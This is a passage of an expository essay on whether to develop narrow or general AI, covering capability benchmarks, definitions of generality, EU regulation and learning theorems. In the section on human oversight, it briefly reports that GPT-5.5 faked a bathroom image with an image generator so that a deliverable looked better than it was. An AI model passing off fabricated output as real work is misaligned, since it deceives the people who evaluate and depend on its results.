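# Narrow or general AI: which to develop, and where people must stay in charge

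## Narrow and general AI: the background to the dispute

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that is built, or permitted, to do only one task or a few related tasks, such as reading chest X-rays. General AI can do a wide range of unrelated tasks, or users can quickly adapt it to them. For most of the field's history, only narrow AI existed. General systems are now on sale to the public, which raises the practical questions of which kind to develop and where people must stay in charge.

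The dispute involves two questions. The first is what kind of AI to develop. Some researchers, companies and campaigners want developers to focus on systems for particular jobs in bounded settings rather than systems that can do almost anything. The second is where a person must be able to check, stop or overrule the machine. Answering one question does not settle the other, though people often confuse them. A program that only reads X-rays could still send patients for surgery with no doctor involved, and a hospital could limit a very general assistant to drafting letters that a doctor signs.

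Nearly all the systems in dispute are built with machine learning. Engineers set up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, feed it examples, measure how far its output is from what they wanted, and adjust each number slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, in a process called training. The finished model's abilities depend on the examples and on what counted as an error, so a model trained only to label photographs of skin can do nothing else.

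A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The most familiar examples are language models, whose basic training task is to predict the next fragment of a text. The training text includes recipes, proofs, computer code and medical case notes, and a model cannot predict all of these well without learning a good deal about each. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data for a particular use. A law firm might fine-tune a language model on its own contracts, and the model would usually keep much of its general ability.

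An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Developers usually make one by wrapping a model in a program that gives it tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and feeds the result of each action back to it until the job is finished. Agency and generality are different properties. A warehouse robot can be an agent with a very narrow job, while a chatbot that only answers questions is general but hardly an agent. People disagree about whether developers facing competition can keep general models as tools for a person who decides and acts.

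### From single-task programs to general models

The early successes in AI were programs built for a single task. Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, used rules that programmers had drawn out of human specialists. MYCIN, at Stanford University, used several hundred if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and suggest antibiotics, but had no rules for unrelated problems such as broken bones. The method depended on specialists being able to state what they did. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) describes this obstacle using the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell, since they carry out many tasks without being able to give the rules. Chess programs avoided the problem because the rules of the game are complete and a computer can search ahead through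 the moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second, but it could not play other games, such as draughts.

Learning from examples dealt with Polanyi's obstacle, but the resulting systems were still narrow. In 2012 AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto, won by a wide margin in a leading competition to sort photographs into a thousand categories, but that was the only task it could do. For several years afterwards, each new task generally meant collecting new data and training a separate model, such as one for faces and another for speech.

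Foundation models broke that pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could translate, summarise and write simple code after seeing a few examples in the user's request, with no retraining. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", regular patterns in how models improve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). El-Mhamdi and his co-authors trace much of the recent interest in general AI to these laws, which gave developers a strong reason to train on every sort of data at once. ChatGPT brought a general model to a mass audience in November 2022.

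*How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) organises the history of AI around the field's changing answers to what intelligence is, rather than as a long preamble followed by a revolution. It argues that the human contribution has moved elsewhere as systems learn more, but has not shrunk. This argument has some merit. The successors of the people who wrote MYCIN's rules choose training data and decide what a model is rewarded for, which is less visible work and probably more consequential.

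Until a few years ago, introductions to AI said that all existing AI was narrow and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most or all intellectual work, was hypothetical. This made narrow AI the default, which nobody had to defend, and let people put off questions about general systems as matters for the far future.

A single general model can now work in many specialised fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that helped engineers through large software migrations, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another that leads in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. How much such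 a model does for a user depends partly on what access that user has. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply to use Mythos.

One can still defend the old remark by setting a stricter standard for "general". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even humans fall short of it. They note that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly compared with an ordinary computer program, and argue that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and his co-authors answer that real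 brains have little of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

If they are right, a model that writes software, designs circuits and does physics is narrow, but so is every person. Saying that "all existing AI is narrow" therefore doesn't help anyone decide whether to build such a model. People can also make that decision without an agreed definition of AGI, because a system can be useful for many unrelated things, and general in that sense, well before it matches people at most of them.

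### General systems in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has produced the best-known measure of progress. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the human time at which its chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works; models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) estimated that leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On 20 November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new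 and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At the older pace, the horizon would have grown from 50 minutes to about six hours by then.

The growth rate looks reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, because a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

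Time horizons are weak evidence of breadth, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks in its earlier set came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that horizons across all economically valuable work would probably differ by several orders of magnitude. The November update added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, although the newer models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year. One likely reason for the weaker results is that developers rely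 on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts and is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

The Remote Labor Index tests breadth more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance commissions, including jewellery design, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis, and measures how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a paid professional's work. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In its announcement of 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

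The best general model still falls short of the professional on more than half of these jobs, and its failures are hard to predict from how long the work takes a person. In the July results, the Center for AI Safety found no tendency for models to succeed less often on jobs that take people longer. Models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

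Results from inside workplaces are less encouraging. The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models averaged 65% on the scoring scheme. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons projected for the same models and finds the projections 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. Those projections were extrapolated from a separate capability index, not measured by METR, so the size of the gap is debatable. The direction of the gap is less debatable, because OpenAI also reports that its models do worse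 on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Still, arguments for narrow AI based on the unreliability of general models should be weighed against how fast those models are improving. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months.

General models have also begun to act for ordinary people. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Dots can, unprompted, browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive said its rival agent, Muse, had drawn more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026).

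### The argument for narrow AI

Advocates of narrow AI stress different things, but the full argument needs four premises:

1. Specialised systems do the job as well as general ones, or better.
2. Specialised systems are safer.
3. Specialised systems can stay narrow even where competition rewards making them broader.
4. Governments, funders and companies can steer research towards specialised systems.

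Few people defend all four. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, quotes his own newspaper essay urging the industry towards "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems", which is mainly a claim about what works and where the effort should go. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add security and ease of auditing as reasons. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation on grounds of performance, but their goal is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important. A system that its users can quickly put to any important task is general, whatever its designers call it, so their argument supports specialisation but doesn't support keeping machines limited.

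The premises are also in tension. If specialised systems performed better, buyers should prefer them and nobody would need to steer development towards them, so the commercial success of general models looks like evidence against specialised systems' better performance. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors suggest another explanation for that success. Software companies gain from all-in-one products because each part makes the others more valuable and customers find it harder to leave, so broad products can succeed whether or not their parts are the best available. They also think policy has pushed development in the wrong direction. In their reading, lobbying left the European Union's AI Act with tighter restrictions on some specialised models than on general ones.

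The moral case for narrow AI rests mostly on safety. Without the safety claim, the argument is engineering advice that companies are free to ignore. The argument could hold even if narrow systems performed somewhat worse, provided they were enough safer to justify the loss. But the gain in safety lasts only as long as the systems remain narrow, so the premise about competition matters more than its modest wording suggests.

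The claim that people should keep control of certain decisions does not depend on any of the premises above, and it applies to narrow systems as much as to general ones. The strict version requires a human in the loop, meaning that nothing takes effect until a person approves it. A looser version has a human on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

The claim rests on two different reasons. The first is that people catch mistakes, and the Remote Labor Index gives a small example. Its automated judge, which was tuned on earlier models, passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model behind it would have noticed. This reason weakens as machines come to make fewer mistakes than the people checking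 them. The second reason is that some decisions, such as whether to use lethal force, should belong to a person who can answer for them, however few mistakes a machine makes.

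## What makes a system narrow

People may call a system narrow by any of five measures: what its makers intend it for, how many tasks it offers users, how varied its training data were, how much it can do, and how much human work it takes to adapt it to a new task. A chess program is narrow by all five, but many newer systems are narrow by some and not others. An argument that holds for systems that are narrow by one measure can therefore fail for systems that are narrow by another.

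### Five measures

Judged by intended purpose, a system is narrow if its makers mean it for one use or a few related uses. Many developers list these uses in model cards, short documents that describe a model. But, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out, people can describe a use at any level of detail. Suppose a social media platform runs a language model to translate messages. People could describe this use as social media, translation, or predicting the next fragment of text. The model looks extremely narrow if its use is predicting text. It looks very general if its use is social media, but so does basic encryption code, which nobody would call general AI.

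The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models and defines them by what they can do, so a company can't escape the definition just by advertising a single use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into various other systems, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

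The European Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for breadth of ability, because breadth is hard to check. Its *General FAQ* gives the test as more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication), together with the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. An earlier working paper had suggested a threshold ten times lower, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a model above the threshold, such as a weather model, can still fall outside the definition if it lacks "significant generality", a phrase the guidelines leave undefined.

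El-Mhamdi and his co-authors prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. They start from its application programming interface, the list of functions that other programs can call. If the list is short and well specified, they regard the system as specialised, however complicated it is inside. They compare such a system to a large company that does its own accounting, sales and personnel work but sells one service.

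This definition is easier to check than one based on intention, but it works badly for chatbots. A chatbot's interface may have a single function that takes a message and returns a reply, and the message can ask for almost anything. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors concede that some functions are more general than others and that their definition is not fully rigorous. Their definition is still better than the financial test in a leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft, which defined AGI by how much money a system could make. By that test, Google's advertising algorithms would probably count as more general than language models.

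Varied training data are a good sign of broad ability, and developers can check for them before anyone uses the system. A model needs highly varied data, usually collected from the web, to be useful for many purposes. The training task is a poor guide to breadth. Predicting text well takes many different abilities, so the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, considers it misleading when people call language models narrow because they learn by predicting text. He adds that developers train the models further on human ratings of many kinds of work, and that the models take on some of the raters' breadth.

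Measured by ability, a system is narrow if it can do only a few things, whatever anyone intended. Aguirre connects this with predictability. Nobody can foresee a top chess program's moves, since anyone who could would be able to beat it, but the program will only ever play chess. People cannot reliably foresee even what kinds of things a general model will do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model developed many abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor predicted. Such unexpected abilities also make a model's breadth hard to measure. Tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way.

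The most unusual measure is human effort. Boris Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls a system narrow if a person has to change it from outside whenever its circumstances call for different behaviour. Kriuk counts hyperparameters, the settings that people choose and training does not, such as how large each adjustment to the model should be. The score is:

adaptivity = (1 − *h* / *h*max) × *ρ*

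*h* is the number of settings people must choose for a typical new task, and *h*max is the number a hand-tuned specialist system needs. *ρ* is the new system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and a new system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the new system scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

Kriuk concludes that foundation models are mostly narrow, because people still write their prompts and decide how to fine-tune them. An equation solver that picks its own step size counts as adaptive, even though it can do nothing else. The monograph is theoretical, with no experiments. Kriuk admits that developers could raise a system's score by moving settings into the training process.

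A larger problem is that Kriuk treats writing a prompt as a kind of tuning. A new employee also needs instructions, but nobody would call the employee narrow for that reason. If a model can switch from contracts to chemistry when a user types a new sentence, its need for that sentence should not reassure anyone who worries about what it can do. The count is a better measure of how much a system depends on people, which is closer to autonomy than to generality.

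### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre distinguishes autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A system can have a lot of one and little of the others. An automatic auction bidder is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general, but weak and passive. DeepMind's AlphaGo is extremely capable, but only at the board game Go.

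Aguirre regards systems like these as the least problematic. He considers systems with two of the properties more widely useful but riskier, and those with all three the most dangerous. He argues that only humans have had all three so far, and that a machine with all three could replace people wholesale. He takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence" and bases his policy proposals on this three-property scheme.

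He also gives a test for each property:

- A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
- It is strongly general if it performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for and can learn new ones.
- It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to manage this across a broad range.

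In March 2025 Aguirre counted driverless cars as autonomous but not general, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as intelligent but not general. He counted GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor intelligent. Classifications like GPT-4's can quickly go out of date, because the test for autonomy includes what someone could easily make a system do, and developers now routinely turn general models into agents. The leading models of late 2026 are strongly general, can be strongly autonomous when run as agents, and match experts in a growing number of fields.

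Aguirre himself gives two reasons for caution about the scheme. First, developers who push one property very hard tend to increase the others, so a highly general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. Second, a system can be dangerous without having all the properties. He would probably put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and took no actions of its own.

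### Where the measures disagree

The five measures give these results for five kinds of system:

| System | Intended purpose | Tasks offered | Training data | Ability | Work needed for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Engineers rebuild or retrain it |
| Driverless car | Narrow | Narrow | Mostly driving | Debatable | Engineers rebuild or retrain it |
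| General model fine-tuned for one job | Narrow | Narrow | Broad | Broad | New instructions or light retraining |
| Diagnostic system directing general models | Narrow | Narrow | Broad | Broad in its parts | New instructions and a new surrounding program |
| Router with many specialists | Broad | Broad | Broad in total | Broad in total | None if a specialist exists, otherwise a new specialist |

Even a chess engine is clearly narrow only if "the system" means the trained program rather than the learning method behind it. DeepMind's MuZero is a learning method that mastered Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games, and Aguirre counts it as general. But each trained copy plays only one game, so someone given the chess copy would just have a chess engine.

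A driverless car, such as one of Waymo's, offers passengers a single service but may need fairly broad abilities to provide it. Aguirre classes it as not general, but says driving is only nominally a narrow task. He writes that a relatively small AI system can drive fairly reliably, but that driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the real world. For instance, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road needs to know that a child may follow it.

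The disagreement is sharper for a fine-tuned general model. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a language model to sort claims and puts it behind a form that accepts only claims. The model has one purpose and users can give it only one task, but it was originally trained on broad data and probably keeps much of its general ability. Anyone who gets past the form can use that ability. Aguirre sees advantages in this kind of mixture. He suggests that developers with a fixed computing budget might spend half on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks. He expects the resulting system to be superhuman in that range, with near-human general intelligence to fall back on.

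A diagnostic system that directs several general models, such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO, also does one job. The models inside it could each draft a contract, but the surrounding program keeps them working on medicine. Aguirre recommends roughly the reverse: composite systems in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can follow. No component comes close to AGI, and only the whole system is both highly general and highly capable.

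A router that sends each query to a specialist model resembles that design. Users can ask it for many things, so it is general by El-Mhamdi's count, although each specialist is narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues discuss a related technique in which one large model sends each input to a subset of its own parameters. They see this as support for specialisation, because the model gets its breadth from specialised parts.

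Specialised parts may well explain why such models perform well, but they don't make the models narrow. As El-Mhamdi and his co-authors point out, anything a computer does consists, in principle, of a huge number of simple, specialised steps. If specialised parts were enough to make a system narrow, no computer system could be general. The people who buy, misuse or regulate a system have to deal with what the whole system can do.

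### Is human intelligence general?

Breadth of ability is usually measured against human ability. Goldfeder and his co-authors reject this standard because they think human intelligence is itself specialised. They write that people who call humans general tend to mean either that an educated adult can do many different things or that a person can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. In their view, both claims are circular because they define generality in human terms and then use humans as the model of it. Evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and they do badly outside that range.

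Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the paper's four authors, made the argument publicly before the paper appeared. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that humans are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough lines of play.

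Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kind of problem it is learning. But he maintained that brains and foundation models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough resources. He also drew a different lesson from chess, finding it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

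In their paper, LeCun and his co-authors deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that humans can do neither. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a universal computer, and add that even if it were, its practical limits would keep it specialised.

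LeCun's side has the better argument about real brains, but neither standard helps much in classifying machines. An ordinary laptop running a suitable learning program would count as general if it had unlimited time and memory, while a chess engine and the latest language model are both narrow when measured against every computable problem. A hospital or a regulator needs to know how many unrelated tasks that matter to people a system can do now or after a little adaptation. By that standard, humans and leading language models are broad, and chess engines are not. Goldfeder and his co-authors grant that humans can do or quickly learn a wide range of things, which is all the everyday meaning of "general" requires.

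### Narrow in use and narrow in ability

The measures disagree mostly because a system's use can differ from its ability. A system is narrow in use if its makers intend it for a few tasks and offer users only those. It is narrow in ability if it could do little else even if someone tried to make it do more. The breadth of the training data is evidence about ability. The work needed to add a new task shows how easily a system that is narrow in use could be broadened. A chess engine is narrow in both use and ability, whereas the insurer's claims model is narrow only in use.

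The four premises of the argument for narrow AI rely on more than one kind of narrowness. The premise that specialised systems perform at least as well as general ones requires only that a system be used for a narrow task. A hospital that wants the most accurate system for reading X-rays has no reason to reject one because it can do other things too. But if the most accurate system is a fine-tuned general model, its success is no reason to build systems with limited abilities.

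The kind of narrowness needed for safety depends on the danger. Narrow use helps against ordinary mistakes, because testers can concentrate on one task. It gives much less protection against theft, misuse or unforeseen behaviour, since a thief who copies the claims model can use it without the form. Those dangers call for narrow ability, and even that is not enough when the single task is itself dangerous, as in virology. Advocates therefore have to show that the same systems both perform well and are safe. Evidence that fine-tuned general models perform well and that chess engines are safe does not show that any one system meets both conditions.

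The premise about competition mainly concerns whether narrow use can last. A company can put a capable general model to wider use by giving it new instructions, but it needs new data and new training to widen what a chess engine can do. So the broader a system's underlying ability, the more the argument relies on companies choosing not to widen its use.

Governments, funders and companies could try to steer research towards either kind of narrowness, but only narrow ability would bring the stronger safety benefits. Narrow ability is also harder to write into a rule, because officials need a way to measure it. The Commission's computation threshold works well enough for extreme cases. Aguirre puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and AlphaFold's at a hundred-thousandth of that, which is about one five-hundredth of the threshold. Officials still have to judge how general a large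 weather model is if it exceeds the threshold.

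## Whether specialised systems do the job better

The argument for narrow AI assumes that specialised systems do the job at least as well as general ones. Both sides cite mathematical theorems, but these are limited evidence for either position. When systems are actually compared, specialised ones do better at work such as predicting protein shapes. Large general models do better at most language work, though often against specialised systems that are much smaller.

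### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as the finding that no single learning method works best for every problem. The exact result is stranger. Suppose a learner sees the right answers for some inputs and has to guess the answers for the rest. The theorem's author, Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares any two learning methods, A and B, after they have seen the same training set *d*. If every possible rule linking inputs to answers is equally likely, then under the usual ways of scoring errors

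E(error | *d*, A) = E(error | *d*, B)

where E(error) is the expected error on inputs outside the training set. For yes-or-no questions, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out, every method averages 50% on unseen examples, which is no better than tossing a coin.

For example, suppose doctors record two yes-or-no symptoms, so that there are four kinds of patient and 16 possible rules for which kinds are ill. A learner is given the right answer for three of the four kinds. Exactly two of the 16 rules fit those answers, and they give opposite answers for the fourth kind, so any guess the learner makes about it is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

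The result applies to specialised methods as much as to general ones, so it gives no reason to prefer a method just because it is specialised. It also has consequences that nobody acts on. Wolpert imagines two scientists who test the same methods on held-out data. One adopts the method that did best, and the other adopts the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well.

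People don't face all possible problems, though. Most possible rules are pure noise, where the answer for one case has nothing to do with the answer for any similar case. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the precise condition under which all methods of searching for the best point of an unknown function perform equally well. The methods tie on a finite set of equally likely functions only if shuffling any function's values among its inputs always gives another function in the set. A set of height maps of real landscapes would fail this condition, because shuffling the heights on a map gives a jumble that doesn't resemble any landscape. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet it.

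Wolpert warns that even if real problems are not spread evenly over all possible ones, so that some methods do better than others, one still has to show which. Goldblum and colleagues try to do so using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. Almost all possible data are incompressible, and at most about one string of bits in a thousand has a program at least 11 bits shorter than itself. But real datasets compress well, and neural networks favour simple patterns even in fields they weren't designed for. The researchers rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, gave them to networks designed for photographs, and still proved useful limits on the networks' errors.

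The earlier paper *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proved that some methods beat others on average if simpler problems are assumed to be more likely. Wolpert objects that such arguments assume a particular distribution of problems without deriving it. His logic is right, but most scientists already make this assumption, and it leaves room for a single learning method to do well in many fields.

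Goldfeder and his co-authors also offer a version of the argument based on resources. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This rules out a system that is good at everything computable, but no company is trying to sell one. For a few thousand useful tasks, the outcome depends on how much the tasks compete for resources and how much getting better at one improves performance on the others.

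### When tasks interfere

Negative transfer happens when training a model on one task makes it worse at another. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists several causes. Two tasks may need different internal descriptions of the same input, so the parameters they share end up suiting neither task well. A task with far more examples can dominate training, so the model learns too little about the smaller task. Training can also become unstable when one task's examples push a parameter higher while the other's push it lower.

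Interference between tasks is easy to produce. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on one task and tested it on a very different one, for 24 pairs of tasks. Performance on the second task generally fell, and it fell further when the two tasks relied on the same parts of the model. Freezing the shared parts during fine-tuning recovered some of the loss. This shows that specialising a model makes it worse at other tasks, but the case for narrow AI needs evidence that breadth makes a model worse at its speciality.

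The evidence on whether specialised systems do better is mixed. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) found that a single computer vision network for all tasks often did worse than separate networks. But a few moderately broad networks, which grouped tasks that helped each other and kept competing tasks apart, could be both more accurate and faster than either one large network or many single-task ones.

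The most detailed measurements concern languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. One set compared models trained on a single language with models trained equally on two. If the two languages neither helped nor harmed each other, the bilingual model would need twice as much text to reach the same level as the single-language model. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto showed marked interference with every other language in the comparison.

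Adding languages to a model of fixed size made it worse at each of them, but the penalty shrank as models grew. Longpre and colleagues fitted this formula for the error in one language:

loss = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ / *D*^β

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of text per language. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from the experiments. They found φ = 0.11, so covering more languages requires a somewhat larger model, and ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own because the model also learns from text in the others. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text.

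Training computation grows with the product of those two numbers, so it rises about 3.8 times. Training four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take four times the original computation. The broad model therefore takes slightly less computation to train than the four combined, but about 40% more than one of them each time someone uses it. Languages are a mild test because predicting text is much the same task in all of them, and less similar tasks might interfere more. Still, the results suggest that developers can offset negative transfer by making models larger, and the leading companies have been willing to do so.

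### What pooling guarantees

Supporters of general systems can cite a theorem too. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that anyone estimating three or more separate quantities can do better overall by adjusting the estimates together, even if the quantities are unrelated. Suppose there are *k* measurements, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, each with an independent, normally distributed error of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. The James–Stein estimator shrinks them all towards zero by the same factor:

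estimate of quantity *i* = (1 − (*k* − 2) / *S*) × *X*ᵢ, where *S* = *X*₁² + … + *X*ₖ²

With measurements of 1, 2 and 3, *S* is 14 and the factor is 13/14, or about 0.93. If the true values are 0.5, 1.5 and 3.2, the results are:

| True value | Measurement | James–Stein estimate | Squared error of measurement | Squared error of James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.86 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
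| 3.2 | 3 | 2.79 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Total | | | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The total error falls, but the error on the third quantity is about four times as large. In a single case like this one, the total could also have risen. The total is guaranteed to be lower only on average over repeated measurements, whatever the true values are.

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tried a version of the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's first 45 turns at bat to predict his batting average for the rest of the 1970 season, shrinking the estimates towards the group's average. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, but the predictions for three players got worse. One was Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter whose estimate the method pulled too far towards the group's average. Efron and Morris note that when *k* quantities are estimated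 together, the expected error on a single one can rise to as much as *k*/4 times its original size, which is 4.5 times for 18 players.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat Stein's result as a statistical argument for generality. They take a specialised estimator for each subset of data and write that a general estimator will have a lower expected error than "the specialised estimators'". A reader could easily conclude that the general estimator does better on every subset. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson explain more clearly in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that shrinkage lowers the expected total error but should not be expected to improve each estimate.

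The difference matters to buyers because a company that sells one model to millions of people with different needs cares about total error, while a hospital that wants to read X-rays cares about errors on X-rays. If the hospital's task is as unusual as Clemente's batting, pooling may make the system worse. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors object to the argument for other reasons. They say that a general estimator may need far more computation and that pooled data are easier to poison. The theorem also doesn't explain well why language models gain so much from varied text. Vassend and colleagues point out that shrinkage helps only slightly when the true values are far apart, so the large gains probably come from structure that the texts really share.

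### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument from the history of AI is *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that researchers repeatedly build knowledge of a field into their programs, gain in the short term, and then lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. In chess, massive search beat methods based on human understanding of the game in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks.

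People often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in favour of general AI, but most of the successful systems it describes were specialised, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's point, which is about where a system's knowledge comes from, but reply that a system can benefit from focusing on one field even if its engineers need to know less about that field. As computing power grows, for example, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

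This reply is sound, but it assumes that the field can supply enough data. Self-play let developers generate as many Go games as their computing power allowed. Most fields have a fixed stock of examples, and repeating them gives diminishing returns, as Longpre and colleagues saw in their models of Hindi and Swahili. A developer who has used up a field's own data can use more computing power only by adding data from other fields. So Sutton's lesson indirectly favours breadth wherever data are scarce.

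### Proteins, weather and scans

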